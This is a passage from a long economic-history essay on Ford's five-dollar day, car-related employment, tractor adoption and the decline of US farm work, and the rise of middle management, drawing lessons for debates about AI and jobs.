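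Ford's profits rose despite the raise, from $27 million in 1913 to $32 million in 1914 and $40 million in 1915. The labour cost of a chassis rose by 43 per cent during 1914, far less than pay did, and its total cost fell slightly. Raff and Summers estimate that output per worker was 40 to 70 per cent higher after the five-dollar day than before it, allowing for the season and a steady upward trend.

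Ford saved surprisingly little by having fewer new people to train after the pay rise. Raff and Summers write the daily cost of a worker as w + (i + q)T, where w is the wage, i the daily interest rate, which is close to zero, q the share of workers who leave each day and T the cost of training a replacement. They put T at a week's pay, or $30, and estimate that q fell by 0.52 percentage points after allowing for the economic slump of 1914. That gives a saving of about 16 cents a day per worker, or about 6 per cent of the pay rise. High turnover caused other problems, such as not knowing how many people would turn up, but it was cheap to replace workers whose jobs took ten minutes to learn.

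Greater effort by workers explains more. Absenteeism fell from 10 per cent to 2.5 per cent in a year. Klann, a foreman, remembered managers telling him they wanted twice the work for twice the wages, so "we just simply turned up the speed of the lines". Workers put up with the faster pace because no other employer in Detroit would pay them as much.

Raff and Summers conclude that Ford's experience supports efficiency wage theory. They make a strong case that Ford's higher pay was above the market rate. Their estimate of how much the raise increased productivity is less reliable, because the chassis line had started only three months earlier and was still improving. Adjusting for a steady trend can't account for a sudden jump in technology. Two years later, Raff changed his mind about the theory. His paper *Wage Determination Theory and the Five-Dollar Day at Ford* (1988) calls efficiency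 wages an implausible explanation and argues that the company shared its exceptional profits because it feared collective action. Workers on an assembly line depend on one another, so a few of them can halt the whole factory by stopping work.

If Raff is right, the workers' gains depended on higher productivity, on Ford having very large profits to share, and on the workers' ability to disrupt production. In 1913 Ford had 96 per cent of the market for cars under $600, and over the five years before March of that year its annual profits had averaged more than the value of its physical assets.

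The gains did not fully last, either. According to Ford and Crowther, average hourly pay rose from 27 cents in 1913 to 60 cents in 1914 and 86 cents in 1920. But prices more than doubled between 1914 and 1920. Adjusted with the price index that Raff and Summers used for the Model T, hourly pay in 1920 was about a third lower than in 1914, though still about 50% higher than in 1913.

### Jobs outside the factory

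Car manufacturing itself became a large industry. The share of American factory workers who made motor vehicles, bodies and parts rose from 1.8 per cent in 1914 to 3.8 per cent in 1919 and 5.1 per cent in 1929 (Eli, Hausman and Rhode, 2021, *Transportation Revolution*). These figures exclude suppliers of steel, glass and rubber, which also hired more people.

Many other jobs came from people using cars. The U.S. Census Bureau's occupation series includes counts of owners and managers in three kinds of business that barely existed in 1910.

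| Owners and managers | 1910 | 1920 | 1930 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car and accessory dealers | 5,000 | 29,000 | 62,000 |
| Filling stations | 2,000 | 15,000 | 89,000 |
| Garages and repair shops | 5,000 | 56,000 | 93,000 |

Together they grew from about 12,000 people to 244,000 in twenty years, an increase more than twice the fall in the number of blacksmiths over the same period. These counts leave out the owners' employees, including salespeople, pump attendants and most car mechanics.

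Road building added more jobs, and fuel taxes and registration fees helped pay for it. Oil companies were losing kerosene sales to electric light, but American Heritage notes that petrol sales more than made up for the loss. It is hard to count how many jobs the car created in either industry, because some of the roads would have been built anyway and part of the growth in petrol replaced work lost in kerosene.

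Cars and trucks took business from carriage makers and from livery stables, which rented out and boarded horses. The Lemelson Foundation's *Are Robots Really Coming For Our Jobs?* says carriage makers "did not survive" Ford's car. That is truer of the trade than of every company in it, since the Studebaker brothers' wagon business went on to make cars. A full account would also have to subtract jobs lost among harness makers, grooms, teamsters and feed dealers, whom the census did not group under one heading. It is reasonable to guess that the car had created more jobs than it destroyed by 1930, given how much travel grew, but the census tables do not give the net number.

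As with blacksmiths and car repair, the people who lost work did not necessarily get the new jobs. A filling station on a main road might be far from the livery stable that closed, and its owner needed money to open it.

### Henry Ford's claim that machines create jobs

In May 1929 Henry Ford told readers of The Saturday Evening Post that people predicting mass unemployment were out of date. "We've been displacing men by machines as rapidly as we have known how," he said, yet his workforce had grown to more than 100,000. The Post's recent retelling gives Ford three employees in 1908, but Raff and Summers put the number at 450. The company was hiring when he spoke. That January, the Sun (Auckland)'s *Henry Ford Will Employ Additional 30,000 Men* (1929) reported Ford's plan to raise production by a fifth within sixty days.

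He gave a fuller version of the argument in *Moving Forward*. A ditch-digging machine displaces men with shovels, but cheaper digging leads to more ditches, and so to more work making and laying pipes. Ford and Crowther distinguish "technological displacement", in which a machine takes over someone's job, from technological unemployment. They accept that displacement happens but say the company had not experienced technological unemployment. When the company abolished a department of 650 men, it moved more than 550 of them to other departments. Its managers thought the remaining hundred would be "better off in another industry". Ford and Crowther do not report whether these men found work elsewhere, which would test their claim.

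The argument is largely right about Ford before 1929. The company used fewer workers per unit of output and still employed more people, as the demand rule predicts when elasticity is well above 1. The argument is weaker as a general law. Ford and Crowther write that machines create employment "if the machines are properly used", which allows them to blame any lasting job losses on bad managers. They also concede that technical progress causes more unemployment when it wipes out whole industries, as it did with carriage making.

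Ford and Crowther's largest number is especially doubtful. They claim that Ford's products had created at least ten or twenty times as many jobs outside the company as inside. For a company with 100,000 employees, that would mean at least one to two million jobs, or about 2 to 4 per cent of the American workforce in 1930. The whole car economy could conceivably have supported that many, but they include "all the business consequent upon a mobile public", much of which would have existed even if people had driven other companies' cars. They do not explain how they reached the figure.

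Car jobs also seem to have grown more slowly than car production before the crash. American vehicle output more than doubled, from about 2.3 million in 1920 to over 5 million in 1929, according to EBSCO. The industry's share of factory employment rose by only about a third between 1919 and 1929. By the end of 1929 there were 19 cars for every 100 Americans, up from 6 ten years earlier, and many families who could afford a car already had one.

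When demand collapsed, American vehicle production fell by about three quarters between 1929 and 1932, and Ford and its competitors laid off huge numbers of workers. The New Republic's *The Great Ford Myth* (1932) accused Henry Ford of exaggerating his employment figures and described heavy pressure on the workers who remained. Ford kept to his view, and Time magazine quoted him during a business recession as saying "the more machines in operation, the more men at work".

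The layoffs during the Depression are poor evidence of how machines affect jobs. Output and jobs fell together because people who had lost their jobs or savings, or feared losing them, put off buying cars. If better machinery had been the main cause, output would have held up while jobs disappeared. Families can postpone a new car more easily than food or rent, so car factories would have cut many jobs in the Depression whatever tools they used.

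The Depression hid what would have happened to car jobs in a normal decade as the market filled up and factories kept improving, so the 1930s don't vindicate Ford either. The evidence from the 1940 census is mixed even for the businesses around the car. The census counted about 65,000 owners and managers of car dealerships, slightly more than in 1930, but only about 66,000 owners and managers of garages and repair shops, down from 93,000. Changes in classification may explain some of that drop, and the Depression could easily explain the rest.

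## Tractors, cotton pickers and the people who left farming, 1900 to 1970

Farming employed far more people than forges or car factories ever did. In 1900 about 10.9 million of the 29.0 million people in the American labour force were farmers or farm labourers. By 1970 about 2.4 million of 79.8 million were. The table shows the U.S. Census Bureau's occupation series, in millions of people.

| Year | Farmers and farm managers | Farm labourers and foremen | Share of labour force | Change in farm workers over the decade |
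|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 37.5% | – |
| 1910 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 30.9% | +6% |
| 1920 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 27.0% | −1% |
| 1930 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 21.2% | −9% |
| 1940 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 17.4% | −13% |
| 1950 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 11.8% | −23% |
| 1960 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 6.0% | −41% |
| 1970 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 3.1% | −40% |

Today the share is below 2 per cent, according to *What steam power and generative AI have in common*, an essay on farming as a case of technological disruption.

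Farming's share of the workforce started falling long before the number of farm workers did. In an older U.S. Census Bureau series, which counts workers from the age of ten, the number of people in agriculture rose from 6.8 million in 1870 to 11.6 million in 1910. Their share of all workers fell from 53 to 31 per cent over the same period, because other employment grew faster. By 1920 the share was 27 per cent and fewer than one farm in twenty-five had a tractor, so tractors cannot explain the first half of the decline.

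The early counts are rough. Census takers visited in April 1910 but in January 1920, when farms have less work to do. The Bureau later removed 631,000 women from the 1910 count of farm labourers and added 783,000 people to the 1920 count. It thought most of these people were unpaid family members. Popular accounts are less accurate still. Quartz (2026) gives a farm share of 41 per cent for 1900, and The Conversation's *Artificial intelligence may take your job. Some lessons from my grandmother* gives 40 per cent for 1920, when the census figure is 27 per cent. The second error makes the decline after the tractor arrived look 50 per cent larger than it was.

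### Why steam failed and the petrol tractor succeeded

Farm work takes a lot of power, especially ploughing, which by one estimate accounts for about 60 per cent of the energy needed to grow wheat. Steam engines were driving mills and railways in the early nineteenth century, and inventors were building steam ploughs by the 1830s. Yet in 1900 American manufacturers sold only a few thousand steam tractors.

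Early steam-powered machines could weigh more than 30,000 pounds, or nearly 14 tonnes. They broke down easily, were dangerous to operate and cost far more than a small farmer could pay. They also did too few jobs to replace horses. A farmer who bought a steam-powered thresher still needed horses to pull it, so the cost of the machine came on top of the cost of feeding and looking after the horses.

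The first petrol tractors had some of the same faults. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, describe the models of the 1900s as giants built on the pattern of steam ploughs. They could plough, harrow and drive a stationary machine with a belt, but could not weed between rows of growing maize or cotton. Manufacturers spent the next three decades making tractors smaller, cheaper and more versatile.

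| Machine or improvement | Tasks it took over |
|---|---|
| Early petrol tractors, 1900s | Ploughing, harrowing and belt work |
| Farmall general-purpose tractor, 1924 | Weeding between rows of growing crops and powering the machines it towed |
| Rubber tyres on new tractors, from 1932 | Hauling loads and moving between scattered fields |
| Combines, corn pickers and hay balers, mainly after 1945 | Much of the harvest of grain, maize and hay |
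| Mechanical cotton picker, mainly after 1945 | Picking cotton |

Henry Ford's Fordson, the first mass-produced tractor, came out in 1917. Ford cut its price from $625 to $395 in January 1922, and in 1923 the Fordson had 77 per cent of the American market. But it couldn't weed row crops, and farmers switched quickly once they could buy a tractor that did, International Harvester's Farmall. Standard models like the Fordson fell from about 92 per cent of domestic sales in 1925 to about 4 per cent in 1940.

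Until tractors could do all the work on a farm, many farmers kept horses or mules to do the rest. In 1940, about four fifths of farms with a tractor also had horses or mules.

Much of the labour that tractors saved had gone into looking after draft animals. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that in 1944 tractors saved about 940 million hours of field work and 760 million hours of feeding, grooming and other animal care, compared with the years around 1919. Together that was about 8 per cent of all the labour American farms needed. Olmstead and Rhode extended the estimate to 1960 and got 3.44 billion hours a year, equal to the work of about 1.7 million full-time workers.

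That is 27 per cent of the fall in farm employment since 1910. The estimate is meant as a minimum, because it leaves out any labour the tractor saved at harvest after 1944, even though the new harvesting machines worked best behind a tractor or had a tractor's engine built in. It also assumes that a farm worker put in 2,000 hours a year, when the usual figure was between 1,640 and 1,790, so the hours saved represent more workers than it counts. Even so, much of the decline must have had other causes, including other machines, better seeds and fertiliser, and better-paid work elsewhere.

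### Why the tractor took decades to spread

The percentages below are the share of farms that reported having a tractor. The Midwestern region runs from Minnesota and the Dakotas down to Kansas and Missouri, and the Southern region is Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi.

| Year | United States | Midwestern region | Southern region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 3.6% | 8.4% | 0.5% |
| 1930 | 13.5% | 26.5% | 2.1% |
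| 1940 | 23.1% | 44.7% | 3.6% |
| 1950 | 46.9% | 71.8% | 18.8% |
| 1959 | 72.3% | 88.0% | 47.2% |
| 1969 | 80.8% | 88.0% | 70.7% |

Tractors appear to have spread faster if one measures their share of pulling power instead of the share of farms that owned one. They supplied 11 per cent of the pulling power on American farms in 1920, 65 per cent in 1940 and 97 per cent in 1960. The two measures differ because large farms bought tractors first and one tractor could do the work of several horses. Farmers could also hire a neighbour with a tractor instead of buying one. In surveys from 1915 to 1922, at least 40 per cent of tractors did some work for hire.

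Olmstead and Rhode argue that farmers took so long to adopt tractors mainly because early models were limited, farms were small and horses were cheap. They tested the effect of farm size with data from every state between 1920 and 1959. This effect is hard to isolate because a big farm makes a tractor worth buying, but owning a tractor also leads farmers to take on more land. In Illinois in 1916, about a third of the owners who found their tractors profitable had enlarged their farms, by 120 acres on average. So they estimated the two effects together, using land costs and the date of settlement to help explain farm size, and tractor and fuel costs to help explain tractor ownership.

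Both effects were real. If cropland per farm rose by 10 per cent, the odds of a farm having a tractor (farms with one divided by farms without) rose by about 8 per cent. But farms grew too little for this to explain more than about 8 per cent of the growth in the logarithm of the odds between 1920 and 1960. The fall in tractor and fuel costs relative to wages explains another 22 per cent. Most of the rest appears only as differences between years, which Olmstead and Rhode attribute largely to better tractors. That is plausible, but any other nationwide change would appear there too.

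They also argue that tractors made horses, their competitor, cheaper. Northern farmers who bought tractors needed fewer horses, so the price of a horse fell. Feed became cheaper too, partly because land that had grown it was now free for other crops. By 1925 a mature horse was worth less than half what it had been ten years earlier, after inflation. Horses became particularly cheap for southern farmers, who could buy animals that the North no longer wanted. Tractor dealers in California even took horses in part exchange and shipped them to the South.

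*Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, by Manuelli and Seshadri, finds little sign that obstacles such as poor information or limited credit held American farmers back from adopting tractors. In its model, farmers have full information, can borrow freely and can rent a tractor by the hour, and each year they choose the most profitable mix of tractors, horses, labour and land. When Manuelli and Seshadri fed in the actual prices and wages from 1910 to 1960, the model's tractor numbers followed the real ones closely. If such obstacles had held real farmers back, tractors would have spread much faster in the model than in reality.

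The reason was wages. Driving horses takes more labour than driving a tractor, so horses cost more to use when wages are high. After inflation, farm wages hardly changed between 1910 and 1930, then halved by 1934. They doubled between 1940 and 1950. For most of the interwar period, keeping horses could have been a sensible decision.

Manuelli and Seshadri then held one input at a time at its 1910 level. With wages fixed, the model had about 30 per cent too few tractors in the late 1950s. With tractor quality fixed, it had far too few in every decade. Fixing horse prices changed almost nothing, because the price of a horse was a small part of the cost of using one. They rank wages above quality in their summary, but these experiments suggest that quality mattered at least as much.

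The close fit is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because Manuelli and Seshadri chose the model's settings to match the number of tractors relative to output in 1910 and 1960, and adjusted productivity to match farm output in every year. The real test is the path between those dates, which the model follows well. The model also treats the country as a single farm, so it does little to explain why Mississippi was twenty or thirty years behind Iowa.

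The two accounts agree that the tractor of 1950 was a different product from the tractor of 1910, and that tractors spread as they became able to do more tasks. This is the most useful point for comparisons with AI. Gross (2017), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, reaches the same conclusion and argues that an explanation of diffusion must account for the number of uses as well as the number of users. The two accounts disagree about whether cheap horses or cheap labour gave farmers more reason to delay buying tractors. The wage evidence looks stronger, at least for the country as a whole.

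### Did machines push people out, or did better jobs draw them away?

People leave farming because farms need fewer of them (labour push) or because other work pays better (labour pull). In both cases farm employment falls and wages rise, so the employment table and the wage records don't show why people left.

Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke (2009), in *Structural Change out of Agriculture*, used prices to separate two causes of workers leaving farming. If farming becomes more productive, food gets cheaper. People do not eat twice as much when food costs half as much, so farming needs fewer workers. If factories become more productive, manufactured goods get cheaper and factory wages rise, which attracts people from the farms. The price of manufactured goods relative to farm goods therefore rises in the first case and falls in the second.

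In their model, that relative price grows each year by more than productivity growth in farming minus productivity growth in the rest of the economy. So if the price falls by 1 per cent a year, productivity must be growing more than one percentage point faster outside farming than in it, which indicates pull. A rise is harder to interpret. The price rises even when both kinds of productivity grow equally fast, because richer people spend most of their extra income on things other than food. Only a large rise indicates push.

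In the American data from 1800 onwards, pull dominated before the First World War and push dominated after the Second. The published version, *Structural Change Out of Agriculture* (Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke, 2011), covers 12 industrialised countries and finds that pull dominated until 1920 and push after 1960. Pull also mattered more in countries where most people still farmed.

This dating fits the census figures well. Farming's share of American workers halved between 1870 and 1920, when farms had hardly any tractors, even though farms kept adding workers for most of that time. Horse-drawn machines were already saving labour, but demand for workers in factories, shops and offices was growing faster.

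The method has weaknesses, though. It assumes that a country uses all the crops it grows, but the United States exported a lot of cotton and wheat. A country that can sell its extra crops abroad at a steady price may respond to better farming by farming more. From the 1930s the government also propped up farm prices, which would make workers pushed out by better farming look as if they had been drawn away by better jobs elsewhere. The 2011 dating also leaves a gap between 1920 and 1960, when farms got most of their tractors.

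The fall in farm employment over those forty years may not have had a single cause. Manuelli and Seshadri's model reproduces much of it, which they take as a sign that push factors were very important. But a main input to their model is the rise in wages, and farm wages doubled in the 1940s largely because war industries and the armed forces were competing for the same people. Better jobs elsewhere made farm labour more expensive, which gave farmers a reason to buy machines. Caunedo, Felix and Manysheva (2025), in *The Origins of Structural Transformation*, find the same link in a different model. When starting a business outside farming becomes cheaper in their model, people leave the land and farms mechanise. If the model doesn't allow farms to mechanise, far fewer people leave.

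The Depression helps test whether jobs elsewhere drew people off farms, because few such jobs were available. In the 1930s, factories laid people off, farm wages collapsed, and the number of farm workers fell by only 13 per cent. Tractor buying also slowed. In the 1940s, when jobs were plentiful again, the number fell by 23 per cent. Machines alone don't obviously explain why people left faster just when other employers were hiring.

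In these studies, "push" means only that productivity grew faster in farming than elsewhere. The model assumes that anyone who leaves a farm finds a job at the same wage, so it can't show whether people left willingly or what happened to them.

### Children who never became farmers

Some of the decline happened without anyone losing a job, because farm children went into other work. The Conversation's essay gives the example of the writer's grandmother, who grew up on a farm where she and her siblings did unpaid work that a tractor could later do in hours. By the time she left school at 17, the farm no longer needed her, so she went to college and became a teacher.

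In *The Human Side of Structural Transformation*, Porzio, Rossi and Santangelo (2022) used census data from many countries to separate the effect of people leaving farming during their working lives from the effect of each new generation being less likely to farm than the one before. The generational effect accounts for nearly half of the global fall in agricultural employment during the twentieth century. They attribute much of the difference between generations to schooling, which prepared young people for other work.

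The American census counted about 2.5 million unpaid family workers on farms in 1910 and fewer than 100,000 in 1970. These were mostly farmers' children and wives, and the drop in their numbers accounts for about a quarter of the fall in farm employment. For many of them, the alternative to farm work was school or a first paid job, so counting them all as displaced workers would be misleading.

But at least half of the global decline came from people who had already started farming and then left. In the United States after 1950, the share may have been higher. If nobody new joins an occupation, retirement shrinks it by about a quarter every ten years, according to the rough estimate used for blacksmiths. The number of farm workers fell by 41 per cent in the 1950s and by 40 per cent in the 1960s, even though some young people were still joining.

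Farmers were older than most workers, which would raise the number retiring. Some also kept their land but took a job in town, so the census recorded them under the new job. Even so, it is hard to get to 40 per cent unless many people also gave up farming in mid-career. The hopeful account, in which farmers' children went to college instead of farming, fits the first half of the century better than the 1950s and 1960s.

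### Tenants, sharecroppers and cotton pickers

Of the people who left farming, the South's tenants and sharecroppers had the least choice. A sharecropper farmed someone else's land in return for part of the crop, usually using the landowner's mule and tools and living on credit until the harvest. The house normally came with the land, so when a landowner did not renew the arrangement, a family lost its work, home and credit at once. Many of these families were Black, and in much of the South they could not vote and could expect little help from the courts.

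The first column of the census employment table counts owners and tenants together, so an owner who sold his farm at a good price and a tenant whose landlord told him to leave each appear as one fewer farmer.

The change came late to the South, and then came fast, because of cotton. The crop needed workers for weeding in early summer and for picking in autumn. A tractor could prepare the ground and, after the Farmall was introduced, do some of the weeding, but picking still took many workers. A landowner who replaced tenants with a tractor in spring might have nobody to pick the cotton in autumn. The economic historian Warren Whatley, whose work Olmstead and Rhode draw on, saw this as a reason for plantations to keep their tenants on yearly contracts and do without tractors.

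Cotton landowners had housed workers all year to be sure of having them at harvest. Two things weakened that reason. From 1933 the federal government paid landowners to grow less cotton, and many of them responded by getting rid of tenants or hiring them back as day labourers. Then, in the 1940s, International Harvester began to sell a machine that drove between the cotton plants and pulled the fibre from the open bolls with rotating spindles. Once a machine could do the autumn work, landowners no longer had to house workers all year.

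Heinicke and Grove, in *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over*, trace the cotton picker's spread between 1949 and 1964. They describe the South's changes after the Second World War as abrupt and unexpected. Workers, especially Black workers, left the cotton fields, and by 1970 most of the region's rural labour force had gone. In the four Southern states in the tractor table, the share of farms with a tractor rose from under 4 per cent to 47 per cent in less than twenty years. The Midwestern region had made a similar change at about the same pace some twenty years earlier.

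The picker was only partly responsible for this. Southerners were already leaving for northern and western cities during the war, when few pickers were in use, and many had good reasons to go besides wages. Landowners who could not find enough workers then had more reason to buy a machine. Whether their neighbours had left for better jobs made little difference to families that wanted to stay, because there was no longer a place for them on the land and the new factory work was often several hundred miles away.

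A study that traced individuals, like the one of telephone operators, would settle how badly the people who left Southern farms fared. Totals for the South cannot show whether a particular sharecropper found steady work in Chicago or only casual work in the nearest town. A great many migrants earned more than they had on the land, but they had been among the poorest workers in the country, so the move could still have been hard and unwanted.

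### When the workers left before the machines came

A policy change in the 1960s allows a cleaner test of whether a shortage of workers leads farmers to adopt machines. From 1942, Mexican men known as braceros came to the United States on seasonal contracts to work on farms. Congress stopped the programme at the end of 1964, expecting farmers to hire Americans and pay them more.

The end of the bracero program shut out almost half a million workers. Some states had relied heavily on braceros and others had used few or none, so Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, could compare what happened to farm wages and jobs in each group. If the policy had worked as intended, wages should have risen faster in the states that lost the most workers. The researchers found no such effect on wages, nor any on the employment of American farm workers.

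When growers could no longer hire braceros, they bought machines where machines were available. California's tomato growers, for example, switched within a few years to a mechanical harvester that they had made little use of before. Growers also moved away from crops that needed a lot of hand labour.

Congress had already excluded the braceros when farmers turned to machines to do the jobs that Americans were supposed to get. This is strong evidence that farmers sometimes mechanised because workers had gone, so it is risky to assume that a new machine caused every fall in farm employment. It also supports Manuelli and Seshadri's view that an invention can go largely unused while labour is cheap. However, the test covers one group of seasonal workers at a time when suitable machines already existed, and the result would probably have been different in 1920.

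Some crops still have no good harvesting machine. Engines could supply the power needed to harvest grain, but soft fruit has to be handled carefully and picked when ripe. According to *What steam power and generative AI have in common*, about 70 per cent of America's hired crop workers are now foreign-born, and about half have no legal right to work there.

### Was the change too slow to cause mass unemployment?

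The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) uses farming to argue that mass unemployment caused by AI would be unprecedented, because new technologies have never spread fast enough to put large numbers of people out of work for a long time. Farming's share of England's workers has been falling since the sixteenth century without a sudden collapse, and America's farm workforce took generations to shrink after the tractor appeared.

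The economist Robert Gordon found that since 1300 output per person in the world's most advanced economy has never grown by more than about 2.5 per cent a year. The Economist argues that new technology therefore cannot have destroyed jobs very quickly, since it is what raises output per person.

Even in the 1950s, when farming shrank fastest, it lost about 290,000 workers a year, according to census figures. That was less than half of one per cent of the labour force. Over the same decade, the number of people in all other occupations grew by nearly 12 million, about four times farming's loss, so the economy could absorb former farmers without a visible rise in national unemployment.

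The ceiling on growth is a weaker argument because it limits only how fast a whole economy changes. One occupation can collapse while total output hardly moves. AT&T's dial exchanges eliminated most of a city's jobs for young telephone operators at once. Farming lost two fifths of its workers in each of two successive decades, which is slow only when measured against the whole labour force.

The Economist points out that in the mid-20th century people switched industries and occupations sometimes at twice today's rate or more, and that many remember the period fondly for its rising wages. This suggests that rapid change doesn't always cause misery. But it is mainly the people who got the new jobs who remember the period fondly, and the cotton picker spread in the same years.

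The article makes a similar case about Britain's Industrial Revolution, which people who worry about AI often cite because wages barely rose between 1790 and 1840. It argues that wages had grown no faster in the previous 50 years, that the number of Britons in work rose from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860, and that steam spread slowly. In 1830, all of Britain's steam engines together had about as much power as 1,000 modern cars. The article attributes the hardship mostly to expensive food, caused by wars and by tariffs on imported grain. *Should We Fear an AI-Induced Jobs Apocalypse* (2026) repeats this point and offers it as reassurance that new technology disrupts work without causing permanent mass unemployment.

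The correction is useful for understanding average wages. It is less useful for understanding what happened to the handloom weavers, because an average can hold steady while one trade is ruined, and total employment can grow because the population grows.

The Economist does not claim that the past rules out an AI jobs crisis. The early signs, it says, would be heavy job losses across many industries and American output per person growing faster than 2.5 per cent a year while wages stagnate and profits jump. It expects any such losses to come in a recession, because most of America's past losses of routine jobs did. Farming was an exception, as its workforce shrank slowly in the Depression and fastest during the long post-war boom, when people who left the land had the best chance of finding other work.

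## The growth of management and the early forecasts of its decline, 1900 to 2019

Management grew while farm employment shrank. The number of managers, officials and business owners outside farming rose from 1.7 million in 1900 to 6.5 million in 1970, when they outnumbered farm workers by more than two to one. Machines helped cause both changes, and management grew partly because railways and large factories needed people to coordinate them.

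A middle manager reports to other managers and supervises employees or lower-level managers. People have predicted the end of this occupation since the 1950s, when companies first bought computers, so there is a long record to check the forecasts against.

### Why railways and factories hired salaried managers

Alfred Chandler's history *The Visible Hand* (1977) gives the standard account of where these managers came from. As late as 1840, he wrote, the United States had no middle managers. Owners ran their own businesses, usually with a few clerks. Goods passed from farm to merchant to shop through a series of separate sales, and nobody directed the whole flow.

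Railways could not work like that, because trains ran in both directions on a single track, over distances that no owner could watch in person. In 1841 two passenger trains on the Western Railroad in Massachusetts collided head-on, killing two people. The company responded by dividing the line into sections, each with a manager who reported to a head office. In the 1850s Daniel McCallum, who ran the much longer Erie Railroad, observed that the superintendent of a fifty-mile line could attend to its business personally, but a five-hundred-mile line needed a system. His system set out who reported to whom and required regular reports by telegraph.

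Factories came to need managers for a different reason, the speed of their machines. In the 1880s a skilled worker could roll about 3,000 cigarettes a day, while the new Bonsack machine could make about 120,000. The machine was cheap to run only if it kept running, so tobacco had to arrive steadily and the cigarettes had to sell about as fast as they were made. The manufacturers who did best set up their own departments for buying, storage, advertising and sales, and employed salaried managers to coordinate them. Chandler argued that large firms replaced market dealings wherever this kind of coordination lowered costs.

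Companies tried to coordinate without merging by forming federations that agreed on prices and output. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, by Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, quotes Chandler's explanation that federations brought small savings but "could not provide the administrative coordination" that became the main function of the modern firm. Alonso and his co-authors are less sure that coordination has to run through a head office. In their model, division managers know things that head office does not, and can do better by dealing directly with one another if their interests are similar enough. Chandler's history therefore explains why big firms needed coordinators better than it explains why they had so many levels of them.

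In the task framework, coordination was new work that mechanised industry created, and people had a comparative advantage in it. It is one of the largest examples of the reinstatement effect, although the people who got the new jobs were rarely those the machines had displaced. The labour economist Paul Osterman gives a similar account of the early twentieth century, according to TruScore's *The Truth About Middle Managers*, a review of his book. In his account, once technology allowed cheap production on a very large scale, companies depended on middle managers to organise it.

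### Foremen, managers and shopkeepers in the census

No census category matches "middle manager". The closest figures in the Census Bureau's occupation series are for foremen, who supervised workers directly, and for a broad group of managers, officials and proprietors outside farming. The table leaves out farm foremen and farm managers.

| Year | Foremen | Managers, officials and proprietors | Both as a share of the labour force |
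|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 162,000 | 1,697,000 | 6.4% |
| 1910 | 318,000 | 2,462,000 | 7.5% |
| 1920 | 485,000 | 2,803,000 | 7.8% |
| 1930 | 551,000 | 3,614,000 | 8.6% |
| 1940 | 585,000 | 3,770,000 | 8.4% |
| 1950 | 867,000 | 5,155,000 | 10.2% |
| 1960 | 1,199,000 | 5,489,000 | 9.8% |
| 1970 | 1,617,000 | 6,463,000 | 10.1% |

The number of foremen grew tenfold in seventy years, while the labour force grew less than threefold. Factories account for much of the early increase. Manufacturing had 90,000 foremen in 1900 and 296,000 in 1920, when moving assembly lines like Ford's were spreading.

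Factories also came to use more foremen per worker. The census counted about 16 factory machine operatives (those without a more specific job title) for every factory foreman in 1900, and about 10 in 1920. Foremen also supervised craftsmen and labourers, so these ratios are not true spans of control (the number of people who report directly to one manager). Some of the change was in job titles, because salaried foremen took over supervision that skilled craftsmen had done in the older workshops. Still, American factories added supervisors faster than machine operatives in the decades when they were mechanising fastest.

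The second column needs more caution because "proprietors" includes anyone who owned a shop. In 1900 about 930,000 of the 1.7 million people in this group were in retail, and most of them were presumably shopkeepers with few or no employees. By 1970 only 1.1 million of the 6.5 million were in retail. Outside retail, the group grew about sevenfold, while the whole group grew not quite fourfold.

This also changes how to interpret the flat share after 1950. Chain stores and other large companies were replacing owner-run businesses. The number of self-employed managers and proprietors fell by more than a fifth in the 1950s and, on a slightly different definition, by about half in the 1960s. So although the total seems flat, the number of managers who worked for somebody else was rising quickly, just when the first forecasts said it should start to fall.

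### The forecast of 1958

In November 1958 two business professors, Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler, published *Management in the 1980's* in Harvard Business Review. They used a new phrase, "information technology", for the combination of fast computers, mathematical methods of making decisions, and programs that might one day imitate higher-level thinking.

Leavitt and Whisler thought that companies had delegated decisions to middle managers mainly because no head office could handle all the information. They predicted that once computers could handle it, top managers would take those decisions back. Computer programs and a small group of specialists would do most of the planning. There would be fewer middle managers, and many of their jobs would become more routine, with lower status and pay. A minority would move up into top management.

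Herbert Simon and Allen Newell expected computers to go further. In a paper from the same year, which Myers quotes in *The Impact of Computers on Management*, they wrote that computers were about to reach "the very core of managerial activity", including judgment and intuition. Simon's 1965 forecast went further still. Myers treats Leavitt and Whisler's article as another case of extrapolating the rapid progress of the 1950s to the 1980s.

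The census instead counted 35 per cent more foremen in 1970 than in 1960, and about a million more managers, officials and proprietors. In *From Middle Management to Knowledge Organization*, Drucker recalls that experts of the early 1950s had expected middle management to disappear by 1980, with a computer or the top managers making every decision. But a middle-management boom began while the predictions were still circulating, and lasted twenty years. "Very few predictions have been disproven so fast and so completely," he wrote. In a later chapter, *Slimming Management's Midriff*, he says that in many companies the number of managers between the front-line supervisors and the top had grown three or four times faster than sales. He gives no supporting data, but he had consulted for many such companies and thought the growth excessive.

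By the late 1980s Drucker was making a forecast much like the one he had mocked: within twenty years, the typical large business would have fewer than half as many levels of management and no more than a third as many managers. Dawn's *Rise of the managers* (2016), a short item from Harvard Business Review, compares his prediction with data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Between 1983 and 2014 the number of American managers, supervisors and their support staff grew by 90 per cent, while total employment grew by about 45 per cent. The group's share of all jobs therefore rose by roughly 30 per cent.

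Technology Decisions' *Management in the 2040s* treats Leavitt and Whisler's article as a model of how to think about the future of management, because they reasoned from lasting principles instead of from particular machines. That view is easier to defend if one looks at where companies now make decisions, as some later research did, rather than at how many managers they employ.

### The layoffs of the 1980s and 1990s

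For a while in the 1980s, the forecasts seemed to be coming true. Large American companies were losing sales to foreign competitors, and investors were buying companies they thought were badly run. Executives and consultants blamed middle managers for slow decisions and high costs. Many firms began delayering, or removing levels of management between top executives and front-line staff. *Middle Management Downsizing*, a 1997 study in the journal Management Science, reports that nearly all of the Fortune 1000, the largest US companies by revenue, said they had cut staff since the early 1980s. It also reports that many people blamed computers for the cuts.

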